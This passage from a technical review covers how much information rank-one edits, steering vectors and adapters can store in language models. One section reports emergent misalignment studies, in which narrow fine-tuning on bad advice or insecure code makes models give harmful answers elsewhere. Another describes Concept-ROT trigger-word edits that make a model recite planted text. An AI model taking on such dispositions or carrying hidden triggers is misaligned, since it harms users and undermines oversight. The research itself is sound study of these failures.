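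With a single target text, n is 1, so there are no other examples to cancel b₁. If the goal is a formal tone, b₁ is noise that ties the vector to the wording of one answer. But the model needs b₁ to recite the text, so adding examples of other texts can't help, because averaging over them would remove it.

The cancellation is never complete. The gradients change as the vector changes, and an optimiser that runs long enough may start to fit details of individual answers. This may explain why, on the code-name tasks in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, adapters in all layers mostly failed to produce the general understanding that a single-layer adapter achieved. The paper suggests that the smaller adapter was less prone to overfitting.

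The same experiments partly show what is left after the wording has cancelled. In one task, the researchers trained the model to take the safer option in invented scenarios, without labelling any option as safe. They then compared the vector that the adapter added with the output vectors of all the tokens in the vocabulary. The ten closest included words for reducing or lowering in English, Chinese and Russian, the Kannada word for "less", and "cautious", but also "clarinet", which has no obvious connection to the task. A vector fitted to particular English sentences would be unlikely to be close to a Kannada word. The vectors for the numerical functions and for another task involving disguised city names had no such readable meaning.

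Many different vectors can select the same behaviour, which makes it easier for an optimiser to find one that works. When the researchers retrained the vector for the same function from different random starting points, the resulting vectors had low cosine similarity with one another. They had equally low similarity with the obvious candidate, the difference between the activations for the function's real name and for its code name.

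### Emergent misalignment from a rank-one adapter

The most closely studied case of a small change with broad effects is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples gives harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 insecure code samples. Later that year, Turner, Soligo and colleagues showed that a single rank-one adapter was enough to cause it.

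Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeated that set-up in *An Emergent Mirage*. They froze all the weights of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model with 14 billion parameters, and trained one rank-one adapter on risky financial advice. They then asked the model eight harmless questions and collected 50 answers to each. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, so that incoherent output from a broken model would not count. The rate of misaligned answers rose sharply once training began.

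Soligo, Turner and colleagues also looked for a shared direction. They computed differences of means in models trained on different kinds of bad advice and found cosine similarities mostly above 0.8, according to Li, Dai and colleagues in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). They could use the direction to induce or reduce misalignment. Because any sufficiently large disturbance might change a model's answers, *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared the real directions with random and perpendicular directions of the same length. In three of the four model families tested, the real directions changed the outcome in 21 to 51 of 115 cases. The random and perpendicular directions changed at most 2.

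Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, made the comparison closest to a single-layer edit. They trained models to take financial risks, to write insecure code, or to play a game in which the model has to get the other player to say a secret word. They tested whether the models could describe what they had learned to do. One set of models had a rank-one adapter on the down-projection of a single layer, the matrix ROME edits, and another had rank-32 adapters throughout the model. The researchers also tried replacing the rank-one adapter with a fixed vector, which they either extracted from the adapter's output or optimised directly. The scores are the share of test answers that correctly described the behaviour.

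| Change to the model | Risky choices | Insecure code | Game, "ring" | Game, "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-32 adapters, all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Rank-one adapter, one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Fixed vector extracted from the adapter | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Fixed vector, optimised directly | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

On the two simpler tasks, the rank-one adapter did as well as one with far more parameters. It did somewhat worse on the game, which Bozoukov and colleagues attribute to the game's greater complexity. Many of the test questions asked for a single word or number, so the scores are better evidence that one direction can select a disposition than that it can control a long answer. *Emergent misalignment on a budget*, an independent study, found that an adapter in one layer of a 32-billion-parameter model was enough to cause emergent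 misalignment, but that vectors extracted from the adapter only partly reproduced it. Unlike a fixed vector, an adapter can vary the strength of its effect from one position to the next.

Other work has cast doubt on how general the shared direction is. The training sets that gave highly similar directions all consisted of people asking for advice and receiving bad answers. Li and colleagues added training sets in other formats and compared the directions across all layers of two 32-billion-parameter models. In one model, the directions for bad medical advice and risky financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77, but those for bad medical advice and insecure code had an average similarity of −0.04. In the other, they rewrote the medical advice as code without changing its content, and the directions for the two versions had an average similarity of only 0.46. Removing the insecure-code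 direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned. The direction therefore seems to reflect the kind of exchange in the training data as well as the harmfulness of the answers.

Li and colleagues also found that the effect weakens with distance, as expected from a graded score. Before any harmful training, they measured how far the activations for each of 822 test prompts lay from the average for the training prompts. After training, the model's answers tended to be less harmful for prompts farther from that average. The rank correlation averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for models without the training. These were not rank-one edits, so this is only indirect evidence about keys, but it suggests that even a broad change is centred on its training examples.

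The relevant kind of closeness is more a matter of task than of topic. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, crossed three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They trained a model on harmful examples from one combination and tested it on all twelve. Misalignment carried over more strongly to other topics with the same task than to other tasks on the same topic. It was also more frequent on prompts that left more room for a coherent but harmful answer. An open question about a financial decision leaves far more room for one than a request to summarise a passage of mathematics.

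*An Emergent Mirage* raises a more basic doubt about whether emergent misalignment is a robust phenomenon. Rao and colleagues trained a model alternately on harmful and harmless financial advice to see how easily it changed back. At first, about 40 harmless examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and further harmful training had little effect. But the harmless answers were much longer than the harmful ones. After matching the lengths, they could make the model misaligned again. They also found no consistent link between the model's behaviour and abrupt turns in the adapter's weights, which Turner and colleagues had reported at the onset of misalignment.

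These results make it harder to say what the rank-one adapter learned, though they don't undermine the claim that it can cause the effect, which Rao and colleagues reproduced. Averaging preserves a property that every example shares, such as answer length, so some of what looked like a change of values may have been a change of style. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) also cites evidence that the reported rate shifts substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and notes that researchers still disagree about why narrow training generalises so widely. A change of style is still as good an example of what fits in one direction as a change of values, because the model could already respond in both ways.

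### Reasoning with thirteen trained numbers

Solving mathematical problems looks like a less promising case, since a solution has to be correct as well as appropriate in manner. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, investigated how few numbers they could train and still improve a model's reasoning. An ordinary LoRA adapter cannot go very low. Even at rank one, adapters throughout a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model have about 2.5 million parameters, according to *How Low Can You Go* (2026). Morris and colleagues therefore designed a smaller kind, TinyLoRA, which changes each weight matrix W to

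W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from W and describe its strongest input and output directions, of which the main experiments used two. The P's are small, fixed random matrices. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which many weight matrices can share.

The researchers trained the model by reinforcement learning on GSM8K, which has 7,500 school-level word problems. The model wrote four solutions to each problem and received a reward for each one with the right final answer. Training just 13 numbers (26 bytes) raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. In further experiments, the researchers tested the model on GSM8K and five harder problem sets. Training 196 numbers raised the average across all six from 40.3% to 53.2%, while training all 7.6 billion parameters raised it to 55.2%.

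Morris and colleagues explain this with a version of the cancellation argument. The model writes new solutions in every round of training, and their wording varies. Wording that doesn't affect the answer is uncorrelated with the reward, so its effects cancel over many samples, while the effects of whatever makes a solution correct accumulate. Training on fixed worked solutions was much less effective, reaching 83% with 13 numbers, which they attribute to the model also being trained to store irrelevant detail.

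They also suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer solutions. This fits a detail in their experiments on harder problems, where the same untrained model has a GSM8K score of 88.2%, a baseline taken from earlier work. Under those conditions, 13 trained numbers added less than 4 points. Much of the 15-point gain may therefore reflect how the model set out its answers rather than a new ability to reason. The effect also depended on the model. Llama models barely improved with fewer than five trained numbers, and Qwen models may have seen similar problems before. Larger models generally needed fewer trained numbers to approach their best performance.

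TinyLoRA uses only thirteen numbers, far fewer than the thousands in a rank-one edit, but it applies them to matrices throughout the model. The experiment shows that selecting a useful way of working can take very little information, but not that an edit to one layer would be enough.

### Where control with one direction fails

A single direction often controls a behaviour unreliably, even when the model already has that behaviour. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tested vectors for a wide range of behaviours, using 250 examples to build each vector and 500 to evaluate it. The vectors had the intended effect on average, but they shifted between 29% and 43% of individual examples in the opposite direction, depending on the type of prompt. For the six least steerable behaviours, around half of the examples shifted in the opposite direction.

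Steering vectors appear to be unreliable for some behaviours mainly because the examples are inconsistent with each other. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that the differences between positive and negative examples had fairly predictable lengths, but for some behaviours pointed in many directions, so their average represents none of them well. Averaging cancels whatever differs between the examples, which includes their wording and, for these behaviours, some of the behaviour itself.

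The distance between positive and negative examples does not help identify such cases. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared this distance with steering success for 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship. A vector can clearly separate two sets of texts even if later layers do not use it to determine which kind of text the model produces.

Some kinds of behaviour also vary along more than one dimension. Beckmann and Butlin describe a 2026 study by Lu and colleagues, who had three models play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and recorded the average activations for each role. Of the thousands of dimensions available, they needed only 4 directions in one model, 8 in another and 19 in the third to account for 70% of the variation between roles.

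A rank-one edit can combine several traits, because a weighted sum of several directions is itself a single direction. One column vector can therefore make a model formal, cautious and slightly humorous in fixed proportions. But it cannot make the model formal about ancient history and humorous about cooking, because that would take two different vectors.

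## How much text one vector can hold

A column vector can hold the exact wording of a passage only if the passage needs no more bits than a network with fixed weights can read out of the vector's few thousand numbers.

### The bits in a passage

The bits of a text are the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the unedited model gives it. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the successive tokens, so the bits add up:

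bits of a text = −log₂ p(first token) − log₂ p(second token, given the first) − …

After "So long and thanks for", the model in the earlier example gave "all" a probability of 0.44, and then gave "the" 0.77. Those two tokens take 1.2 and 0.4 bits to encode, while a token with a probability of one in a thousand takes 10. Predictable prose therefore takes far fewer bits than a list of random words of the same length.

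Counting the possible edits shows why an edit has to supply these bits. Under greedy decoding, an edited model gives exactly one response to a prompt, so 2ᴮ different edits can produce at most 2ᴮ different texts. Because the probabilities of all texts sum to 1, as many as 2ⁿ texts can each have a probability of 2⁻ⁿ. A method that works for any of these texts therefore needs B to be at least n. Individual texts can need fewer bits, because greedy decoding only requires the right token to rank first, and the edit doesn't have to change anything for tokens that already do.

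In principle, this number of bits is also enough. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) point out in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* that arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, can use the model's own probabilities to pack a text into almost exactly that many bits and unpack it again. But an edit doesn't come with an unpacking program. The model's later layers have to decode the text from the inserted vector, and nobody trained them to do that.

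In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) found that encoding extracts from books with Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, took about 3.1 bits per token. At that rate, a 50-token passage takes about 155 bits and a 200-token passage about 620. A token drawn at random from this model's vocabulary of 128,256 takes at least 17 bits on average, so 50 of them take at least 850.

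### The price of a behaviour

A formal tone needed 4 bits in the earlier example, however long the answer. Harder abilities need more bits, but that number doesn't grow with the length of the output either.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) defines the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. The program can use a trained model, which doesn't count towards its length, but its code and any prompt, training data or adapter weights it contains do count. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so the researchers built many programs and recorded the shortest for each score.

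Before any adaptation, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the school-level math problems in GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits raised the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. Another of 3,992 bits raised a smaller model's English-to-French translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference text. These programs contain about as much information as 1,300 to 1,400 tokens from a book, but they improve answers and translations for any number of problems and sentences.

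Some abilities required longer programs. Vergara-Browne and colleagues needed about 5 million bits to get their best GSM8K score from Olmo3-7B as it stood after pretraining. For versions that had been through later stages of training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference to the score. The developers had included GSM8K's training problems in those later stages, which may explain part of the drop in program length.

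In an extreme case, Morris and colleagues trained just thirteen numbers to improve mathematical reasoning. At 16 bits each, these numbers hold at most 208 bits, which would be enough to store about 67 tokens of a book.

### One trained vector in front of a frozen model

Kuratov and colleagues measured how much text one vector can make a model produce. They put a vector at the start of the input, where the numerical code for a first token would go. Keeping the model's weights fixed, they adjusted the vector by gradient descent until the model gave a high probability to one text. They trained a separate vector for each text, using up to 5,000 optimisation steps, which took 10 to 20 minutes for the larger models and longer texts.

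The experiment used 50 extracts from books at each length tested. The criterion was that the model predict more than 99% of the tokens correctly under teacher forcing. Llama-3.1-8B met it at 1,568 tokens but not at 2,048, the next length tested.

The model might have seen these books in training, so the researchers repeated the test with fan fiction published after October 2024. The limit was again 1,568 tokens. They also tested sequences of words drawn at random from a list of 100,000, where knowledge of grammar and plot doesn't help. For each kind of text, they calculated the information gain, which is the number of bits needed to encode the text without the vector minus the number needed with the vector.

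| Text | Longest text (tokens) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Books | 1,568 | 4,866 |
| Recent fan fiction | 1,568 | 4,769 |
| Random words | 792 | 4,541 |

The limit in tokens is half as high for random words, but the limit in bits is nearly the same. Kuratov and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the length. The vector reproduced a text perfectly if the model's uncertainty about the text, measured in bits, was below a cut-off specific to that model. For texts above the cut-off, the vector removed a roughly constant number of bits. For example, a vector for a 6,000-bit text would leave about 1,100 bits of uncertainty.

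The cut-off depends heavily on the network that reads the vector. Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3.2-1B both take input vectors of 2,048 numbers, but the information gain on books was 793 bits for Pythia and 2,120 for Llama. Kuratov and colleagues suggest that newer models use more of the vector's capacity because they had better pretraining. Mamba-1.4B still reproduced 512 tokens, even though it has no attention to look back at the vector. More vectors also hold more text. Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 512 tokens from one vector and 7,168 from 16.

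The 99% criterion allows 15 errors in 1,568 tokens, which matters when the model generates from its own previous tokens. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment at 1,568 tokens. Accuracy averaged 99.96% under teacher forcing but only 40% under greedy decoding. If accuracy under teacher forcing is perfect, there is no gap, because every token ranks first when the correct tokens precede it. Greedy decoding therefore picks the correct first token, then the correct second, and so on to the end.

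They therefore lengthened the text one token at a time. They optimised the vector until the model produced the first token, then added the second token to the target and continued optimising the same vector. They repeated this until a fixed number of steps was no longer enough to reproduce the target exactly. Llama-3.1-8B then reproduced 1,438 tokens on average without an error under greedy decoding, with an information gain of 4,391 bits. The standard deviation was 380 tokens, so some texts stopped well short of the average. One vector can thus produce exact recall at nearly the length that Kuratov and colleagues reported.

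Even these figures depend partly on how well the search worked. When Tarasov and colleagues restricted the vector to a plane with 256 adjustable coordinates, and optimised the plane along with the vector, the average rose to 1,697 tokens for Llama-3.1-8B and from 335 to 957 for SmolLM2-1.7B. The restriction cannot increase how much text a vector can hold, so the unrestricted search must have missed vectors that would have held more.

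Sastre and Rosá (2025), in *Memory Tokens*, independently found that one vector was enough for Llama 3.1 8B to reproduce all 60 texts they tried: 20 short pieces of a recent blog post, 20 longer pieces averaging 213 tokens, and 20 Spanish passages from a university website averaging 237. Smaller models did worse. Llama 3.2 1B reproduced 15 of the short pieces but only one of the longer ones, although Kuratov and colleagues had reached 512 tokens with the same model. The gap is large even allowing for Kuratov and colleagues' looser criterion. Sastre and Rosá used far larger optimisation steps and stopped after 3,000 of them, so their search probably explains much of the gap.

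They also reported that, on Llama 3.1 8B, successful searches took an average of 147 steps for the short pieces, which were about 23 tokens each, and 708 for the longer blog pieces. ROME's usual limit is 20 steps.

### Adding the vector inside the network

An edit adds its value to the residual stream partway through the network, at a position that already holds a token. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) tested a similar method in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, using the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. For each target sentence, they optimised one vector, added it to the model's activations, and let the model write by greedy decoding from only a start token. The sentences came from film dialogue, books, news and Wikipedia. Most had fewer than 40 words, and the longest group had up to 128.

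| Where they added the vector | At every position (BLEU) | At the first position only (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 6, after attention | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Layer 7, after the MLP block | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| Input embedding | 34.0 | not listed |
| Just before the output probabilities | 6.7 | not listed |

A BLEU score of 100 means the output matched the target. The result for layer 7 at the first position is the closest counterpart to a ROME edit, which also adds one vector after an MLP block at one position. It shows that a vector added there can determine the wording of a whole sentence, even in a very small model.

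The same vector was nearly useless just before the output, where no layers remain to turn it into different tokens at different positions. Adding it to the token embeddings at the input scored 34, but placing it in front of them as a separate vector, as Kuratov and colleagues later did, scored 81.7 on the book sentences. Even 50 separate vectors at the input scored slightly below one vector in the middle layers.

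Subramani and colleagues also shortened the vector from 768 free numbers. The score fell to 83 with 384 numbers and to 43 with 192, and it fell most for long sentences. Shuffled sentences were harder to recover than normal ones, and strings of random tokens were harder still. The vector's capacity in GPT-2 is therefore limited, and texts with more bits reach the limit sooner.

In a larger model, the number of layers that process the vector also matters. Tarasov and colleagues cut Llama-3.1-8B down to its first few layers, briefly retrained what was left so that it could still write, and measured how many tokens it could produce from one vector. One layer produced 97 tokens, two produced 184 and four produced 400, compared with 1,438 for all 32. They also blocked attention to the vector one layer at a time in the full model and found that recall depended on the earliest layers. An edit in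 a middle layer takes effect after those layers, so it may hold less text than an input vector. But if four layers can produce 400 tokens, the layers above a typical edit are probably enough for 50.

When a single vector makes a model recite a long text, the model seems to rely partly on its own earlier output. *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation* (2025) tested generating a whole text in a single run of the model, without feeding tokens back in. One trained vector then produced no more than a single token, while two suitably arranged vectors produced hundreds. In ordinary generation, the later layers can use the tokens already written to track the current place in the text, so a single vector doesn't need to mark every place.

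These vectors act more like instructions to reproduce a text than like summaries of it. Sastre and Rosá could not get a model to use the stored text for anything except reproducing it. Tarasov and colleagues put a trained vector before the passage it encoded and asked Llama-3.1-8B to choose the best continuation. Accuracy fell from 62% to 41% (chance is 25%), even though the model could still read the passage. A vector that selects a tone, by contrast, still lets the model answer the question.

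### Bits per trained weight

A rank-one edit changes a matrix that acts at every position, so it could hold more than a single vector. Tan and colleagues measured the capacity of adapters by training them on sequences of random tokens. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a set of 2,048, which comes to 11 bits per token and 704 bits per sequence. Because the tokens were random, knowledge of language can't reduce that number. If a sequence takes only 200 bits to encode using the trained model's probabilities, the adapter must have stored the other 504. They added up the stored bits over all the sequences and increased the number of sequences until the total stopped rising.

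Most of the tests used a model with 2.2 million parameters, which was small enough to train for 256,000 steps.

| What they trained | Trained numbers | Bits stored per number |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 2,215,488 | 3.95 |
| Rank-16 adapter, all matrices | 196,608 | 3.40 |
| Rank-5 adapter, MLP only | 38,400 | 3.06 |
| Rank-8 adapter, attention only | 36,864 | 2.03 |
| Rank-one adapter, all matrices | 12,288 | 2.39 |
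| 190 input vectors | 36,480 | 0.19 |

The figure for the whole model is close to the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured in GPT-style models trained from scratch (*How much do language models memorize?*). Adapters store fewer bits per parameter, but the rate rises with the adapter's rank.

How much an adapter can store also depends on where it is placed. The MLP adapter stored 1.5 times as much as an attention adapter of nearly the same size. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a standard language model, the gap was wider, at 2.27 bits against 0.53, though the attention adapter was sensitive to the optimiser's settings. Tan and colleagues suggest that an MLP adapter does better because it changes the stream directly at the position where the model makes its prediction, while an attention adapter works through averages over earlier positions. ROME edits the MLP's down-projection,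 so its edit is in the part of the layer that can store more.

Prompt tuning, which here trained 190 input vectors, stored about a sixteenth as much as an MLP adapter of similar size. That is only 36 bits per vector, compared with more than 4,000 for the single vectors in Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama vectors also stored more per number, at about 1.2 bits, or six times the small model's rate. But the two experiments differ in almost every respect. The small model has four layers and vectors of 192 numbers, and its prompt had to store 64 random sequences at once. Tan and colleagues also ran this experiment only once. The low figure is a reason not to treat the capacity of an input vector as constant, but it is weak evidence about larger models.

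Rank-one adapters on all the matrices of Qwen2.5 stored 2.00 bits per number in the 1.5-billion-parameter version and 2.22 in the half-billion one after 16,000 steps. With 64,000 steps, the figure for the smaller model reached 2.53 and was still rising. An adapter also has to undo some of what the model has already learned. Qwen2.5-0.5B favours text that resembles language, so before training it gave the random sequences probabilities equivalent to 1,068 bits each. An adapter has to remove 364 of those bits before any of a sequence counts as stored.

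### Demonstrations and rewards

An adapter does not necessarily use all its capacity. Tan and colleagues trained the same adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with supervised training on the correct answers and with reinforcement learning. Both methods reached about 94% to 96% accuracy on three-digit addition. They then estimated how much information each method had stored specifically about its 2,000 training examples, by subtracting the result for adapters trained on other sums and given the same test. The estimate was 193 bits for supervised training and 57 bits for reinforcement learning.

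They also planted secrets, such as an invented user's two-digit code, that appeared only as training answers. Supervised training stored 92% of the bits in the two-digit codes and 60% of those in eight-digit identifiers, while reinforcement learning stored none. Even when a two-digit code appeared 64 times in the training set, the model guessed it in at most 10 of 1,536 attempts, so it almost never received a reward.

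In their work on mathematical reasoning, Morris and colleagues explain that a reward of either 0 or 1 carries at most one bit. Four attempts at a problem therefore supply at most four bits of useful information, while a worked solution supplies all the bits of its wording. This helps explain why supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match the performance of reward-based training. A model would produce a given 155-bit passage about once in 2¹⁵⁵ attempts, so a reward for an exact match would practically never arrive. Verbatim recall therefore requires training on the passage itself, with an edit large enough to store all of its bits.

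### The sum for Llama-3.1-8B

According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the residual stream of the 8-billion-parameter model has 4,096 numbers and the inner vector of its MLP block has 14,336. The configuration listed in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) gives 16 bits for each number. The value in a rank-one edit is a vector of 4,096 numbers, so it can take at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ different settings. Dividing by the cost of a random token gives the ceiling that Kuratov and colleagues use:

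4,096 × 16 / log₂ 128,256 = 65,536 / 16.97 ≈ 3,860 tokens

No model comes near this limit. The best single vectors for Llama-3.1-8B used about 7% of the 65,536 bits. Many different vectors produce the same text, and the finest digits of each number probably don't affect the output. Similarly, *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found that models store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, even when the precision of each parameter is cut to 8 bits.

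A rank-one change to the down-projection consists of a column of 4,096 numbers and a row of 14,336, or 18,432 in all. At the 2.0 to 2.5 bits per number that Tan and colleagues measured for rank-one adapters on Qwen2.5, it would store roughly 37,000 to 46,000 bits. An older result from *Memorization for Good* (2023) suggests that this order of magnitude is reasonable. GPT-2 memorised 3,000-token messages with only 10,000 free parameters, though these controlled changes throughout the model.

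A closed-form edit such as ROME cannot use all of that room. The subject determines the key, and gradient descent finds only the value, as *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) points out. The row's 14,336 numbers would be the same whether the target were one word or a chapter, so only the column's 4,096 numbers can store any of the passage.

| Estimate for Llama-3.1-8B | Free numbers | Bits | Length in prose (tokens) |
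|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-one adapter, both vectors trained | 18,432 | 37,000–46,000 | 12,000–15,000 |
| Column vector alone, at the same rate | 4,096 | 8,200–10,200 | 2,600–3,300 |
| One input vector, as measured | 4,096 | 4,400–4,900 | 1,400–1,600 |

The second row probably overstates a ROME edit's capacity. Tan and colleagues trained both vectors of each adapter together, in every layer of the model, for thousands of steps, and the adapters could add a different amount at each position. A ROME edit adds its value in one layer and, in effect, at one position. Tan and colleagues also tested no model larger than 1.5 billion parameters. The third row is a better guide because it comes from the right model and from a single vector at a single position, but that vector entered at the input and had no fixed cap on its norm. A tight cap would reduce the capacity, but these experiments don't show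 by how much.

Still, 50 tokens of prose need only about 155 bits, and the lowest capacity in the table is about 30 times that. Subramani and colleagues recovered sentences of this length from one vector in the middle of GPT-2, which has less than a fiftieth as many parameters as Llama-3.1-8B. So when an edited model like Llama-3.1-8B fails to reproduce a few dozen tokens, a lack of storage in the vector is not a plausible explanation.

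## Why exact recall fails long before the vector is full

Fifty tokens of prose need about 155 bits, less than 4% of the information that a single vector has made Llama-3.1-8B reproduce exactly. Yet exact recall from single-layer edits starts to fail at about this length, and sometimes sooner.

### The 50-token test

*Concept-ROT*, which describes one edit as "inherently limited", includes a small memorisation test in an appendix. The researchers edited layer 8 of Gemma-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B so that the word "tartan" would make each model recite an unrelated text. The texts were the first 1 to 50 tokens of randomly chosen passages from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset. The prompt contained only the cue word and the markers that chat models expect around a user's message. The researchers ran ten trials and repeated them under several limits on the new value's norm.

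After each edit, the probability of the full target given the cue was lower for longer targets. A looser norm limit allowed longer targets. The exact figures depend on the cue word and the layer, which determine the key, but the pattern held in the other variations tested.

Grimes and colleagues did not find this surprising, since the edit changed one layer, was meant to act at one position, and used a value with a capped norm. The test varied only the cap, so it is good evidence that the cap matters but doesn't show how much the layer or the position contributes.

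### The same decline in standard editing methods

Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AnyEdit*, found a similar decline in two widely used methods, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. MEMIT, a successor to ROME, can insert many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. AlphaEdit is a variant of MEMIT that confines the change to directions that stored keys do not use. Both still optimise a new vector at only one position in the prompt. Both got much worse once the target was longer than about 30 tokens, in tests with answers of up to 458 tokens on mathematics, poetry, news, code and chemistry.

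Jiang and colleagues attribute failed edits to the target's low probability and its distance from the edit. To test the effect of probability, they used MEMIT on Llama3-8B-Instruct with 200 samples of each kind of knowledge, from simple facts to code. Edits tended to fail when the unedited model had given the target a low probability. To test the effect of distance, they cut texts to different lengths, added random noise to the prompt and measured how much the target's probability changed. It changed less for longer targets, and edits of those targets succeeded less often.

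Length complicates both findings. A longer text has a lower probability because it has more tokens, so improbability and distance would increase together even if only one of them caused the failures. The noise experiment is also limited because adding random noise shows how much the model's predictions depend on the prompt, but not how far an optimised vector can reach.

### Scores on UnKEBench

UnKEBench, a 2024 benchmark, tests whether an edit can insert a whole paragraph. Each of its 1,000 paragraphs is the desired answer to a question, such as how different animals perceive colours. The paragraphs are counterfactual, which helps to separate what the edit added from what was already in the model. Each entry also includes a rewording of the question and several narrower questions about details.

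Jiang and colleagues inserted one paragraph at a time and had the model answer with almost no randomness, close to greedy decoding. They scored the answers with ROUGE-L and with a semantic score from a separate network that compares the meanings of two texts. The table gives both scores for the original questions.

| Edit | ROUGE-L, Llama3-8B | Semantic score, Llama3-8B | ROUGE-L, Qwen2.5-7B | Semantic score, Qwen2.5-7B |
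|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.67 | 63.18 | 25.88 | 64.18 |
| ROME | 23.74 | 72.16 | 31.52 | 74.73 |
| AlphaEdit | 26.59 | 73.92 | 42.77 | 80.48 |
| MEMIT | 30.49 | 76.21 | 38.04 | 78.03 |

The unedited Llama model scores nearly 24 on ROUGE-L because any two English paragraphs on the same question share some words in the same order. ROME exceeds this baseline by only 0.07, which is within the margin of error, yet it raises the semantic score by 9 points. The edit moved the answers closer to the target's meaning but not measurably closer to its wording, so this single experiment shows the contrast between broad behaviours and exact recall.

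One of the test paragraphs describes the career of a journalist called John Mayne. After a MEMIT edit, the Llama model's answer matched the target for five words, "John Mayne is a journalist", and continued with "and writer" where the target has "who has been working". The rest was a plausible answer in the model's own words. Like the target, it named The Guardian as one of his employers, but it added the BBC.

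### A bound that restates the success rate

Jiang and colleagues conclude that edits at one position face an "efficacy barrier", which they state as a formal proposition. For N pairs of a prompt Xᵢ and a target Yᵢ, they give the upper bound on the success rate as

η = (1/N) · Σ sign( P(Yᵢ | Xᵢ) − max P(Y′ | Xᵢ) )

P is the probability the edited model assigns to an output, and the maximum is over every output Y′ other than the target. The edit is the one that maximizes the target's probability. The sign function returns 1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones.

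The paper defines efficacy, its term for the success rate, as the share of cases in which the target is the model's most probable output. Its supposed upper bound on efficacy, η, is the average score when each of these cases counts as 1 and every other case counts as −1. If efficacy is E, then η = E − (1 − E) = 2E − 1. With 80 successes in 100, E is 0.8 but η is 0.6, so the success rate exceeds the bound. Counting failures as 0 instead of −1 fixes this, but then η equals E and the proposition is a tautology.

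Even the repaired version is not quite a ceiling. Suppose the vector that makes the target most probable gives it 0.40, while a rival output has 0.45. A different vector might succeed by giving the target only 0.30 but holding every rival below 0.20. This can't happen if some vector raises the target above one half, because the vector that makes the target most probable then also raises it above one half, and no rival can be more probable.

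The formula also has no term for length, norm, vector size or number of layers, so it cannot predict where edits will begin to fail, and someone has to run them to find out. It also assumes the best possible vector, whereas real edits use whatever vector a short search finds. "Efficacy barrier" is therefore a name for the low scores, which have to be explained by the individual causes.

### Strict scoring and compounding errors

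Because the probability of a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, small shortfalls multiply:

| Probability of each token | 50-token passage | 200-token passage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.00004 |
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

If an edit gave each correct token a probability of 0.95, the edited model would do very well on one-word answers. With random sampling, though, it would recite a 50-token passage correctly only about one time in thirteen. To recite the passage nine times in ten, it would need a probability of about 0.998 for each token.

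The effect appears even in very short answers. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports MEMIT's success rate on ordinary left-to-right models for answers of one to four tokens, with 200 facts at each length. Llama-3-8B scored 0.98, 0.95, 0.92 and 0.89, so each extra token multiplied the rate by about 0.97. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 1.00 to 0.95. If the same factors applied up to 50 tokens, Llama would succeed about 20% of the time and Qwen about 43%. This is a rough extrapolation from short factual answers, with different facts at each length, but it shows that success can become rare without the vector reaching a limit.

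The optimiser's stopping rule can also make exact recall fail before the vector is full. If the loss is an average over the target's tokens, as in Sastre and Rosá's experiments, ROME's threshold of 0.05 lets optimisation stop when the probability of a 50-token passage is only e^(−0.05 × 50), or about 0.08.

Under greedy decoding, the right token only has to rank first. A probability above one half guarantees this, because the probabilities at each position sum to 1, which leaves less than one half for all the other tokens combined.

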